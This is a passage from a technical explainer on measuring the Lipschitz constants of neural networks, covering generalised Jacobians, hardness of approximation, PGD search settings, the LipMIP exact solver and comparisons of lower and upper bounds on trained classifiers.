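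This ceiling is 20 for the MNIST radius of 0.1, about 65 for the CIFAR-10 and SVHN radius of 0.031, and 400 for the Restricted ImageNet radius of 0.005. The difference in radius alone can therefore change the ratio at the edge of the ball twentyfold, even for the same classifier and the same complete switch from one class to another. Measuring outputs in ℓ2 lowers the ceiling to √2/ε, and measuring them in ℓ∞ lowers it to 1/ε.

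The centred maximum has no such ceiling, because the best point may be much closer to x than ε. A classifier that switches completely within a distance of 0.001 has a ratio of almost 2,000, whatever the radius of the ball. The ceiling does apply to E(ε), the version that divides by ε, at every radius.

Yang and colleagues published an average ratio of 425.71 at a radius of 0.031. If they computed it from probabilities, at least one image would need a ratio that high, which requires a point at most 2/425.71, or about 0.0047, away from the image. That is 15 per cent of the radius, or little more than one step on the 0–255 brightness scale. An ℓ∞ search tends to move to the edge of the ball, where probabilities can't give a ratio above 65, so an average of 425.71 would be strange. Logits are a much simpler explanation because they have no upper limit. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off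 of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* also states that Yang and colleagues measured logits.

### Kinks and generalised Jacobians

The derivations above assume that a Jacobian exists, but a ReLU network has kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the slope changes abruptly. Jordan and Dimakis handle them with the generalised Jacobian, which Frank Clarke introduced in 1975. At a given point, it consists of every limit of the Jacobians at smooth points approaching that point, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For |x| at 0, the slopes on the two sides are −1 and 1, so the generalised Jacobian is the interval from −1 to 1. For a continuously differentiable function, it contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

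Their theorem concerns a function f that is Lipschitz on an open region X, for any choice of input and output norms:

$$L(f,X)=\sup\{\lVert G\rVert : G \text{ is in the generalised Jacobian of } f \text{ at some } x\in X\}.$$

Here L(f, X) is the local Lipschitz constant. This version of the result covers ReLU classifiers with any number of classes, whereas earlier versions covered only smooth functions, often with a single output. One half of the proof uses the straight-line argument, which still works despite the kinks because a Lipschitz function is differentiable almost everywhere. For the other half, Jordan and Dimakis start at a point where f is differentiable and its Jacobian norm is close to the supremum, then move a tiny distance in the steepest direction. The ratio between those two points is nearly as large as the Jacobian norm.

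The region must be open, meaning it excludes its boundary. For example, the ramp is 0 throughout the ball of radius 0.05, so its local constant there is 0. But the generalised Jacobian at the boundary point 0.05 contains every slope from 0 to 10, so including that point would wrongly give 10.

The region also has to contain the straight line between any two of its points. Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem for any open set, but their proof uses this line. If the region doesn't contain it, the equality can fail. For example, a function that equals 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval has zero slope on both but a positive Lipschitz constant. A ball contains the line between any two of its points, so this problem doesn't arise for local constants on a ball around an image.

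The theorem gives no equally strong result for the centred maximum. Consider the function min(|x₁|, 10|x₂|) of two pixels, centred at (0, 0), where several linear regions meet. Its output is never more than |x₁|, so the centred maximum is 1 at every radius. But just beside the x₁ axis the output changes ten times as fast as x₂, so the local constant is 10 at every radius. The two quantities therefore never agree here, whereas at a smooth point of a ReLU network they agree once the ball is small enough. A test image is unlikely to lie exactly on a kink, but it can lie so close to one that the two agree only at an impractically small radius.

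Kinks can also mislead the software that computes gradients. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function in a roundabout way, with σ for the ReLU:

$$I(x)=2x-\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x).$$

For positive x this is 2x − x, and for negative x it is 2x + (−x), so in both cases it equals x and has slope 1. At x = 0, automatic differentiation has to assign a slope to each ReLU at its kink. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, assigns 0, so both ReLU terms drop out of the derivative and PyTorch returns a slope of 2.

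An estimate based on computed gradients could therefore be twice the true Lipschitz constant. A measured ratio avoids this error because it uses only the model's outputs at two points. In the example, the outputs at 0 and 0.01 are 0 and 0.01, so the ratio is 1, as it is for every other pair of points. A wrong gradient may lead the search to a poor point, but that can only make the search value too low.

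Jordan and Dimakis also show that if a ReLU network is in general position, every slope that the chain rule returns belongs to the generalised Jacobian, whatever value between 0 and 1 the software assigns at a kink. They define general position to mean that the kinks of the network's units meet only as randomly placed surfaces would. With d inputs, the kink of one unit has dimension d − 1, any intersection of two kinks has dimension d − 2, and more than d kinks never meet at one point. The identity example is not in general position because it has one input and two units whose kinks are both at 0.

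Almost every choice of weights and biases gives a network in general position; the exceptions have zero volume in parameter space. Designers can still create exceptions on purpose, for instance by leaving out the biases, which makes the kinks of all first-layer units pass through the all-zero input, a completely black image.

### No fast method has a useful guarantee

Better search settings raise the search value on many models, but no efficient method is guaranteed to come close to the true constant on all of them. Earlier work had shown only that computing the exact ℓ2 constant is NP-hard, which left open whether a fast method could always get within, say, a factor of two. Jordan and Dimakis rule out such a method for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, even for networks with a single output.

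Their theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is unproven but widely believed. The hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve 3SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time, and it implies that P ≠ NP. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every ReLU network with d inputs to within a factor of $d^{1-c}$, for any constant c above 0. So the unavoidable error in the worst case grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs.

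An independent set is a group of vertices in a graph with no edges between them, and finding the largest one is among the hardest problems to approximate. Jordan and Dimakis's proof converts this problem into a network with one input and one main unit for each vertex. A vertex's unit switches on only when its own input is close to +1 and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1. The units of two neighbouring vertices can't be on together, so the vertices whose units are on always form an independent set. With suitable output weights, each unit that is on can add exactly 1 to the gradient norm. The largest gradient norm therefore equals the size of the largest independent set, so approximating the norm is as hard as approximating that size.

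The proof covers the whole input space, but its steepest points all lie within ℓ∞ distance 1 of the origin, so the argument also applies to the local constant in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin.

A small change extends the result to the centred maximum. If all the output weights are 1 and the ball is centred at the origin, every main unit is off at the centre and the output there is 0. At the corner with +1 for each vertex in an independent set and −1 for all the others, each unit in the set contributes the same small amount δ, so a set of k vertices gives a ratio of kδ. Points closer to the centre give smaller ratios, because the contributions shrink faster than the distance. The centred maximum is therefore δ times the size of the largest independent set, and just as hard to approximate.

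A hardness theorem rules out a proof that ten steps, or a thousand steps with twenty restarts, always get within a fixed factor of the maximum. But it concerns worst-case networks, such as those built to encode graph problems, and the search may still do well on a network trained to classify photographs. Its quality on trained networks therefore has to be measured experimentally. LipMIP, the exact solver by Jordan and Dimakis, makes some of those experiments possible, though it takes exponential time in the worst case.

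### Ten outputs and 512 sign patterns

The 2020 choice of norms can make the maximum harder to find, even for a linear model f(x) = Ax. Its Jacobian is A everywhere, so the centred maximum and the local constant both equal the norm of A at every radius. With a single output, one sign step finds the maximum, as in the earlier example with the sum of 3,072 pixels. But when several outputs are measured in ℓ1, moving a pixel in one direction can increase the change in one output and reduce it in another.

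A model with two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, 5x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 5x₂, shows how a search can miss the maximum ratio. If both pixels rise by ε, both outputs rise by 4ε and the ratio is 8. If one pixel rises by ε and the other falls by ε, the outputs change by 6ε and −6ε and the ratio is 12, which is the maximum. A search with small steps can get stuck at (ε, ε), because moving only one pixel inwards lowers the ratio and moving both together leaves it at 8. The search gets stuck at a ratio of 8 whenever both outputs have the same sign at its starting point, which happens for 40 per cent of uniformly random starts. It can therefore end a third below the true value even though the model has no kinks or misleading gradients.

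With many pixels and many outputs, finding the best combination is NP-hard. Alon and Naor (2006) prove this in *Approximating the Cut-Norm via Grothendieck's Inequality* using the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that the most edges run between them. They turn each vertex into an input and each edge into two outputs, which are the difference between the inputs at its ends and the negative of that difference. Raising an input by 1 puts its vertex in one group, and lowering it by 1 puts it in the other. Each edge between the groups then adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the ℓ1 norm of the output, and each edge within a group adds 0. The norm of the matrix is therefore four times the largest number of edges that can run between the groups.

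*Upper bounds for Grothendieck constants, quantum correlation matrices and CCP functions* (2023) reports that the problem remains NP-hard to approximate to some fixed error even when every entry of the matrix is −1, 0 or 1. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (2009) extends the hardness beyond ℓ1 outputs, to ℓ∞ inputs with ℓp outputs. But two popular alternatives are easy to compute for a linear model. With ℓ∞ on both sides, the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and with ℓ2 on both sides, it is the largest singular value, which standard software computes quickly.

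Unlike the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, the norm of a matrix has a fast approximation with a fixed guarantee. Alon and Naor give a randomized method whose result is, on average, more than 0.56 times the true norm. They also note that no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 12/13 of the norm unless P = NP. Bhattiprolu, Lee and Tulsiani, in *Separating the NP-Hardness of the Grothendieck problem from the Little-Grothendieck problem*, lower that limit to slightly below 2/π, or about 0.64.

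These theorems are about matrices in which both dimensions grow. A CIFAR-10 classifier has thousands of inputs but only ten outputs, and that makes its Jacobian norm easy to compute exactly. An absolute value |z| is the larger of z and −z, so the ℓ1 norm of an output change is the largest total that anyone can get by choosing a plus or minus sign for each output. Once the signs are fixed, the total is a single linear function of the pixels, and its maximum is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. This gives

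$$\lVert A\rVert=\max_{t\in\{-1,1\}^{10}}\lVert A^{\top}t\rVert_1 ,$$

a special case of an identity that Bhattiprolu and colleagues record for any matrix. Ten signs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Reversing all ten signs doesn't change the result, so 512 patterns are enough.

The two-pixel example has two patterns. Adding the outputs gives 4x₁ + 4x₂, with a total of 8, and subtracting them gives 6x₁ − 6x₂, with a total of 12. For CIFAR-10, each pattern takes about 30,000 additions, and an ordinary computer can do the roughly 16 million needed for all 512 in a fraction of a second. The method doesn't extend to many classes, because a hundred classes would need 2⁹⁹ patterns, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

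For a ten-class network, ten backward passes give the Jacobian at a test image, and the 512 patterns give its exact norm. Unless clipping interferes, the centred maximum is at least this norm, so a search that returns a lower value has missed the maximum. The best pattern also shows which pixels to raise and which to lower, and a point a short distance from the image in that direction is a good starting point for the search. Evaluating the model there gives a measured ratio, which is valid even if the backward passes return a wrong slope at a kink.

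The same idea removes the absolute values from the search over the whole ball. For each sign pattern, the search can maximize the signed total of the output changes divided by the distance. A network isn't symmetric about x, so reversing the signs can now change the result, and each of the 1,024 patterns requires its own search. This takes a lot of compute per image but is possible for a small sample. It still doesn't guarantee finding the maximum, because each search has to maximize a nonlinear function with a single output, and the theorem by Jordan and Dimakis applies to that case.

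## Experiments that vary the radius and the search settings

The centred maximum cannot fall as the radius grows, but theory does not determine how much it rises in a trained network. Experiments can only estimate the increase from search values. If these values differ between two radii, either the model is steeper farther from the image or the search worked better in one ball than in the other.

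### An attack on six CIFAR-10 networks

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* reports an adversarial search on six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The search ran 1,000 PGD iterations per training image in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, which is enough to shift each of the 3,072 pixel values by 0.009. In the table, the number in a network's name is its width. Each network was trained once, and its entry is the largest value over the training images, using the ℓ2 norm for both inputs and outputs.

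| Network | Jacobian norm at original images | Jacobian norm at attacked images | Two-point ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN 5 | 148.29 | 139.54 | 118.21 |
| CNN 7 | 633.68 | 658.03 | 507.00 |
| CNN 10 | 756.37 | 739.00 | 601.16 |
| CNN 20 | 172.15 | 173.07 | 140.54 |
| CNN 30 | 123.61 | 129.13 | 102.74 |
| CNN 40 | 106.35 | 102.14 | 86.84 |

The two-point ratio is the change in the model's output between an image and its attacked copy, divided by the distance between the two images. It is the only column of the three that contains search values.

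The largest Jacobian norm changed by between −5.9 and +4.5 per cent when the attacked images replaced the originals, and it fell in three of the networks. The paper describes similar behaviour at other radii, where stronger attacks raised the loss on test images considerably but the largest Jacobian norms stayed close together. Random Gaussian noise also hardly changed the norms in a separate test on small networks. The paper concludes that attacking the images improves the estimate too little to justify the extra computation.

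The last column is a reason to be careful with that conclusion, because it shows that every two-point ratio is 17 to 21 per cent below the Jacobian norm at the original images. The centred maximum is at least that norm, so the search missed a higher ratio in all six networks, unless clipping to valid pixel values ruled out the steepest direction.

The objective probably explains much of the gap. The paper doesn't name the objective, but it describes the search as a slightly modified PGD attack, and PGD normally maximises the classification loss. The paper also tracks how far the attack raises the loss. An attack that maximises the loss can miss the direction in which the logits change fastest, even in a linear model. Suppose a two-class model has logits 10x₁ + x₂ and 10x₁ − x₂. Changing x₁ moves both logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged,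 so the attack changes only x₂. The ℓ2 ratio is about 1.4 in the x₂ direction and about 14 in the x₁ direction.

The step size may have contributed too. It began at 10, twenty times the radius, and shrank by 5 per cent after every iteration. If the attack normalises its gradients, as ℓ2 attacks commonly do, each of the first 45 steps was longer than the ball's diameter, so the search landed on the boundary every time. The last 800 of the 1,000 iterations would then have had almost no effect, because their steps added up to less than 0.01.

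The experiment is decent evidence that high-loss points near these images are no steeper than the images themselves. But the search did not even recover the centred maximum at radius 0, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much that maximum rises between radius 0 and radius 0.5.

### Random directions at several radii

Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, varied the radius for two text-to-image models, FLUX Dev and FLUX Schnell. Both models start from noise and repeatedly predict a velocity, which the sampling program uses to update the noisy image. FLUX Dev normally takes 50 steps and FLUX Schnell takes four. Ziv and Sharif wanted to know whether FLUX Schnell's velocity is more sensitive than FLUX Dev's to small changes in the noisy image or in the model's weights.

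They used random search. For each of 500 images, they drew k perturbations, scaled each one to a fixed fraction ε of the noisy image's norm, and kept the largest ratio of velocity change to perturbation size, both measured in ℓ2. They then divided Schnell's value by Dev's for each image and took the median of these quotients. When perturbing the weights, they scaled the perturbation separately in each block.

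| What they perturbed | Directions (k) | Relative radius (ε) | Schnell's estimate divided by Dev's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 4 | 0.001 | 4.70 |
| Noisy image | 8 | 0.001 | 4.76 |
| Noisy image | 16 | 0.001 | 4.79 |
| Noisy image | 8 | 0.0001 | 4.88 |
| Noisy image | 8 | 0.01 | 3.72 |
| Weights | 8 | 0.001 | 4.45 |
| Weights | 8 | 0.01 | 4.44 |
| Weights | 8 | 0.03 | 4.09 |

Ziv and Sharif report that each model's estimate scales strongly with the radius, so a single model's estimate means very little unless the radius is given with it. The ratio of Schnell's estimate to Dev's is much more stable, although it drops by 22 per cent between relative radii of 0.001 and 0.01. Schnell is several times as sensitive as Dev even after that drop, but a shift of that size would matter for a closer pair. For example, the same study gives a ratio of 1.01 for another fast model against Dev, and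 such a shift could move it clearly above or below 1.

The strong dependence on the radius is a little suspicious when the perturbations are this small. In a smooth model, the ratio in any one direction should settle to a fixed value as the perturbation shrinks. The velocity may really be that nonlinear, but rounding could also explain the result, since it distorts ratios most at short distances. Ziv and Sharif trained a safety modification for these models partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with rounding errors of up to 0.4 per cent. A perturbation of 0.1 per cent would largely vanish in such rounding. They don't give the number format for the sweep, so this is only a possibility, but anyone repeating it should use at least single precision.

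Ziv and Sharif regard eight directions as enough because sixteen gave nearly the same comparison. Eight may be enough for a stable estimate, but with thousands of dimensions that estimate can still be far below the maximum.

Searching random directions can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a linear model with 10,000 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 100 and leaves lengths in all the others unchanged. The best of eight random directions will usually give a ratio of about 2. A second model that stretches every direction by 5 always gives 5. The random search therefore makes the second model look two and a half times as steep, even though the first model's true constant is twenty times as large. Schnell and Dev's table is good evidence about typical perturbations but much weaker evidence about the worst ones.

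### How distance changes the ratio for softmax

Softmax is a convenient test case because estimates can be checked against its exact constant, 1/2. *Softmax is $1/2$-Lipschitz* applied random perturbations of several sizes to the softmax inputs inside trained models, and no estimate exceeded the true constant at any size. For the language models GPT-2 and Qwen3, the estimates reached 0.4999 and 0.4995 on prompts from a set of common-sense questions. In CartPole, a simple control task, the estimate was 1.9996 for a sharpened softmax with a true constant of 2.

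Random perturbations came much closer to the maximum here than they would on an image classifier, probably because some of the softmax inputs were so short. CartPole has two actions, so its softmax input has two entries. In GPT-2 and Qwen3, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the second token's softmax input also has two entries. The reported value is the largest over all tokens, heads and layers, so a few short inputs are enough to bring it close to 1/2.

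The direction of the step matters more in higher dimensions. The paper gives a ten-entry example with two equal entries far above the other eight, where a step of 0.0001 in the steepest direction yields an estimate of 0.49999995. A random direction from the same point would typically yield about 0.16 in the ℓ2 norm. For the class scores of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the random estimates stayed well below 1/2 even with 25,000 images. Two likely reasons are the high dimension and the model's confident predictions.

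For two inputs, it is easy to calculate the largest ratio at each exact distance. The table uses ℓ∞ for inputs and outputs and compares a centre where both logits are equal with one where the first logit is ahead by 4:

| Distance from the centre | Logits equal | First logit ahead by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.498 | 0.039 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.166 | 0.288 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.098 |

The slope is steepest where the two logits are equal. When they are equal at the centre, the ratio falls as the perturbation grows, because longer steps include shallower parts of the function. If one logit instead leads by 4, the slope at the centre is shallow and the perturbation must be larger to reach the steep part, so the ratio peaks at about 0.29 when the perturbation is 2.8.

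Ziv and Sharif, like the softmax paper, placed every perturbation at a fixed distance from its centre, so their estimates can fall as the radius grows, as the ratios in the table do. The largest value found at a given radius or any smaller one estimates the centred maximum for that radius. For the two columns above, this correction changes the values at a distance of 10 from 0.050 and 0.098 to 0.498 and 0.288.

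*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) gave an early sign of a gap between local slopes and measured ratios. For AlexNet and GoogleNet, two early image classifiers, the largest local value found numerically was of order 1, while the ratios in an extensive test on ImageNet photographs were of order 10⁻³. Both figures compare squared sizes, so the ordinary slopes are roughly 1 and 0.03. Distance may explain part of this thirtyfold difference, but the ratios on photographs were not necessarily measured along the steepest direction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the radius.

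### Step size and iterations

The detailed evidence on step size here comes from attacks that maximise a classifier's loss, so it applies to the ratio only by analogy. Doldo and colleagues ran PGD on seven CIFAR networks for 500 and for 1,000 iterations, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and a fixed step size of 2/255. Doubling the iterations lowered accuracy under attack by at most 0.09 percentage points. It made no difference on four of the networks, the same four where unsuccessful attacks typically started to cycle within about 40 iterations.

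A fixed step makes cycles likely because it restricts the search to a grid. If the search starts at the original image and changes each pixel value by ε/4 at every step, each value can take only nine levels, from ε below its original value to ε above it. In one cycle on a CIFAR-10 network, Doldo and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.7 between the sign patterns of successive steps. That means roughly 15 per cent of the pixel values, about 460 of them, reversed direction at every step, while the others stayed at the edge of the ball. A smaller step might let those 460 values settle.

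The error from a coarse step depends on the shape of the peak. On the narrow ramp described earlier, a step of ε/5 jumped over the steep part, and the search ended at a ratio of 0. In the softmax example with a lead of 4, the same step size works much better. With a radius of 5 and a start at 0.5, the search ends up alternating between distances of 2.5 and 3.5, and its best ratio is 0.285, only 2 per cent below the maximum. A trained network may contain both kinds of peak, and nobody can tell in advance which kind lies near a given image.

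The effect of adaptive step sizes alone is harder to judge, because the comparison between Auto-PGD and fixed-step PGD changes several settings at once. Auto-PGD also used momentum and divided its 500 iterations among five random starts, whereas fixed-step PGD could use all 500 on one. Fixed-step PGD was the stronger attack on one CIFAR-100 network, reducing accuracy to 45.02 per cent, compared with 56.48 per cent for Auto-PGD. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 58.38 per cent, compared with 59.61 per cent for fixed-step PGD.

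How much a single attack misses also varies between datasets. For all but one of the ImageNet networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, accuracy under fixed-step PGD was within one percentage point of accuracy under a stronger ensemble of attacks. On CIFAR-100 the difference was as large as seven points. A ratio search that works well on one set of networks may likewise miss larger ratios on another, so its settings need testing on the networks being measured.

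### What to report

A small sweep on a sample of images is enough to catch most of these problems before anyone runs the full measurement:

1. **Maximise the ratio itself.** Compare each search value with the Jacobian norm at the original image, in the same norms. That check would have flagged the two-point ratios of all six CIFAR-10 networks.
2. **Use several radii**, for example a quarter, a half, one and two times the radius of interest. Search each ball independently at first, to expose failed searches, then carry the best point for each image into the larger balls and report the corrected values as well.
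3. **Vary the step size and the number of iterations.** Steps of ε/5, ε/20 and ε/80 cover a useful range. With a fixed step, a single run of 200 iterations also supplies the results for 10 and 50, provided that the program records the best ratio so far. The smallest step needs at least 80 iterations to get from the centre to the edge, so its early results will look poor.
4. **Restart from different points**, including some very close to the image, and report how much the best ratios differ between starts. If they differ widely, more starts would probably find something higher.
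5. **Give the distance at which the search found each maximum.** Readers who use another radius can then tell whether the value is also a lower bound for theirs. A maximum at the edge of the ball suggests that a larger radius might give more, and one at a millionth of a pixel unit is probably rounding error.
6. **Describe the measurement completely**: both norms, logits or probabilities, adversarial or random search, the number format, and how the images are summarised. If the summary is a maximum, the number of images matters too. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the largest Jacobian norm in a random 50,000 training images was on average 21 per cent below the largest in the whole training set.

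Searching 100 images with four radii, three step sizes, five starts and 200 iterations takes 1.2 million forward and backward passes. This is twelve times as many as the 2020 ten-step search used on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but far fewer than 1,000 iterations on every test image would take.

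## How close the estimates come to exact values and upper bounds

Longer runs and extra restarts can reveal that a search stopped too early, but measuring how far its best ratio lies below the true maximum requires the exact constant. A solver can compute this constant for a very small network. For a larger one, a certified upper bound limits how much the search can have missed.

### An exact solver for small networks

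Jordan and Dimakis built LipMIP, which they present as the first method to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with distances in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. It uses their theorem that the local constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region. The gradient of a ReLU network depends only on which units are on, so LipMIP looks for the on/off pattern with the largest gradient norm among those that occur in the region. A network with 60 hidden units could have up to 2⁶⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁸, which is too many to try one by one. LipMIP therefore uses a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers.

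For a network with one output and an ℓ∞ ball, the steps are:

1. Write the ball as a lower and an upper limit for each pixel.
2. Pass these limits through the network layer by layer to get a guaranteed range for every unit's input. If the range is entirely positive, the unit is always on. If it is entirely negative, the unit is always off.
3. Give each undecided unit a variable a, equal to 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and add linear constraints that tie a to the sign of the unit's input.
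4. Write out the forward pass. The weighted sums are already linear, and a ReLU's output is its input times a.
5. Write out the backward pass with the same variables. It starts from the output weights and, at each layer, multiplies by a and by the transposed weights, so the gradient flows only through units that are on.
6. Add up the absolute values of the gradient's entries and maximise the total.

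Because the forward pass is part of the program, the solver can't choose a pattern that no point in the ball produces.

Steps 4 and 5 multiply two variables, which a linear constraint can't do directly. If x lies between l and u, four inequalities replace the product y = ax:

$$y\ge la,\qquad y\le ua,\qquad y\ge x-u(1-a),\qquad y\le x-l(1-a).$$

When a is 0, the first two force y to be 0. When a is 1, the last two force y to equal x.

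The ramp from the earlier sections is a network of this kind, with one input and two units: f(x) = 10σ(x − 0.05) − 10σ(x − 0.06). Its slope is 10a₁ − 10a₂. Within 0.1 of 0, each unit can be on or off, but the second is on only when the first is. That leaves three patterns, with slopes of 0, 10 and 0, so the solver returns 10. A gradient search that started at 0.01 got stuck in a flat region and found a slope of 0. The solver avoids this because it doesn't need a starting point.

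The centred maximum here is only 1.67, so the gap between a search value and LipMIP's answer includes both the search's shortfall from the centred maximum and the difference between that maximum and the local constant.

A modified program could find the centred maximum, which is the largest ratio of output change to distance from the centre. For a trial value t, a solver would maximise the output change minus t times the distance. If the result is above 0, some point has a ratio greater than t, and if it is exactly 0, none does. Repeating this with successively better values of t would determine the maximum. The method needs only the forward pass, which earlier robustness verifiers had already written as a mixed-integer program.

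LipMIP also handles several outputs. With outputs measured in ℓ1, as in the 2020 formula, the solver optimizes jointly over the input and a weight between −1 and 1 for each output, which covers the 512 sign patterns described earlier without listing them.

### Random sampling against the exact value

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to evaluate seven other methods. They trained 20 networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and tested the methods on 20 randomly centred ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 for each network. They also trained 20 networks on synthetic data, with ten inputs and hidden layers of 20 to 30 units, and tested the methods over the whole cube of inputs between 0 and 1. The errors below are averages relative to the exact local constant, with distances measured in ℓ∞.

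| Method | Kind of value | Error, MNIST | Seconds, MNIST | Error, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gradients | Lower bound | −42.0% | 0.33 | −32.7% |
| CLEVER | Heuristic | −37.0% | 20.6 | +28.5% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 69.2 | 0 |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39.4% | 0.23 | +362.4% |
| FastLip | Upper bound | +63.4% | 0.002 | +388.1% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +113.9% | 20.6 | +39.1% |
| SeqLip | Heuristic | +119.5% | 0.02 | +99.0% |
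| Layer product | Upper bound | +212.7% | below 0.001 | +997.0% |

The first row is the largest gradient norm at 1,000 random points. CLEVER, the extreme-value method of Weng and colleagues, used 512,000 random gradients and extrapolated from the largest ones. Neither method uses adversarial search, so the table shows how much random sampling misses but not how close a PGD search would come. PGD moves towards steeper points, but its ratios average the slope along a line, while a sampled gradient gives the slope at a single point.

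Taking many more samples helped little. CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients on the MNIST networks, and its average error was still −37 per cent. On the synthetic data it overestimated the exact constant by 28 per cent. An extrapolated value can be above or below the exact constant, so it can't serve as a lower bound.

With distances in ℓ1, random gradients fell 44 per cent short on the MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1 and 35 per cent short at 0.2. On untrained networks with 16 inputs they fell 30 per cent short. Across the paper's comparisons, the shortfall was between 29 and 44 per cent. Shortfalls this large on tiny networks make it hard to trust a sampled maximum on a large classifier to within a few per cent.

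The estimates' accuracy may also depend on where the ball is centred. The ℓ1 comparison used random points in the unit cube, which look like noise. The empirical Lipschitz constant uses balls around real images, where a trained network may behave differently. When Jordan and Dimakis followed a two-input network through training, the estimators' absolute errors grew, so a method that looks accurate on a freshly initialised network still needs to be checked on the trained one.

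LipMIP's running time makes it hard to compare estimates with exact values more often. It took an average of 69 seconds per MNIST ball, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds. Jordan and Dimakis think it is unlikely to scale to state-of-the-art image classifiers.

Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound but can save little time. On a set of random networks, the full computation took 363 seconds on average. Stopping once the solver reached a gap of 10 per cent took 356 seconds and left an average error of 9 per cent. Stopping at a gap of 100 per cent took 133 seconds and left an average error of 92 per cent.

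### Steep points that nobody sampled

*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* takes a different approach and asks which of two cheap bounds lies nearer the truth. Its clearest example has only two inputs, so a computer can sample the whole space densely. The training set is 45 points in three overlapping clusters, and the classifier has two hidden layers of 100 units. With ℓ2 distances for inputs and outputs, the values are:

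| Source of the value | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest Jacobian norm at the training points | 135.8 |
| Largest Jacobian norm at a million points in the input square | 144.2 |
| Product of the layers' constants | 389.1 |

The training points give a value only 6 per cent below the dense sample's 144.2, while the layer product is 2.7 times as high. Sampling a square twice as wide also gave 144.2. According to the paper, the training points give a close estimate because they lie near the boundaries between classes, where the output changes fastest. That is plausible, but the overlapping clusters help a good deal, because the classifier had to reach 100 per cent training accuracy and so its boundaries had to pass between neighbouring points.

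Dense sampling is also much more convincing in two dimensions than in thousands. A million points on a regular grid in this square are 0.01 apart, so only a very narrow steep region could fall between them. A million random points have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting a region that fills three millionths of the space. In a CIFAR-10 ball, a region half as wide as the ball in each of the 3,072 directions fills about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of it, which is far too little for random sampling to find.

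For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, the upper bound from the layer product is about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm in 200,000 training images. Even before training, the layer product was around 10²⁷. Errors of this size build up easily in a deep network. If the product overestimated the contribution of each of 50 layers by a factor of 6.3, it would be about 10⁴⁰ times too high.

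The paper infers that the lower bound is closer to the true Lipschitz constant and supports this with a denser sample for a related network, ResNet18. The sample consists of averages of pairs drawn from the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest Jacobian norms. The distribution of norms at these averages shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. A similar check on a small network, with more than a million data points and mixtures of them, also gave a maximum much nearer the lower bound than the upper.

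In all of Jordan and Dimakis's comparisons that include both methods, random gradients also came closer, as a ratio, to the exact constant from LipMIP than the layer product did. On the synthetic networks in the table, for instance, the sampled value was about two-thirds of the exact constant, and the layer product was 11 times the exact constant.

But an average of two photographs is only another sample, and this test doesn't search for the steepest point near an image. It shows that the steepness at typical points on and between images is far below the layer product. It can't exclude a narrow region ten or a thousand times as steep as any of the samples. Part of the enormous gap may also be real, because the two bounds cover different regions: the layer product applies to every possible input, including ones far from any photograph. The paper's claim concerns an "effective" constant, limited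 to the data and its neighbourhood. This is easier to defend than a claim about the global constant, though adversarially perturbed images also lie in that neighbourhood.

The paper gives no upper bound for vision transformers, a more recent kind of image classifier. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, so multiplying the layers' constants can't give a finite bound. Attention is a smooth function, so its local constant on a ball is finite, but bounding it requires a method that takes into account the restriction to that ball.

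The 21 per cent shortfall mentioned earlier, for 50,000 ImageNet images, comes from a test with a pretrained ResNet18. The paper computed Jacobian norms on the entire training set and then drew 1,000 random subsets of each size:

| Images in the subset | Average maximum | Shortfall from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 20.87% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 15.69% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 10.54% |
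| 400,000 | 262.2 | 5.92% |

Each doubling of the number of photographs raises the maximum by 13 or 14, with little sign of levelling off, so more photographs would probably raise the full-set value of about 279 too. The paper used subsets because computing the norms on all of ImageNet, at a single point in training, takes almost as much computation as training ResNet50. If the same pattern holds for ResNet50, the maximum from its 200,000 images is about a tenth too low, which is a very small error compared with the gap of 40 orders of magnitude.

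A 20 per cent difference between two models, though, could easily come from unequal sample sizes. The average in the 2020 definition doesn't have this problem, because a smaller sample makes an average noisier but doesn't bias it downwards.

### Certified bounds for a single ball

A useful upper bound for a ball has to account for which units can switch on or off inside it. To do this, FastLip passes the pixel limits forward, as in LipMIP's second step, and marks each unit as on, off or undecided. It then works backwards to find a range for every entry of the gradient, and returns the largest norm that these ranges allow. The calculation took two milliseconds on the MNIST networks.

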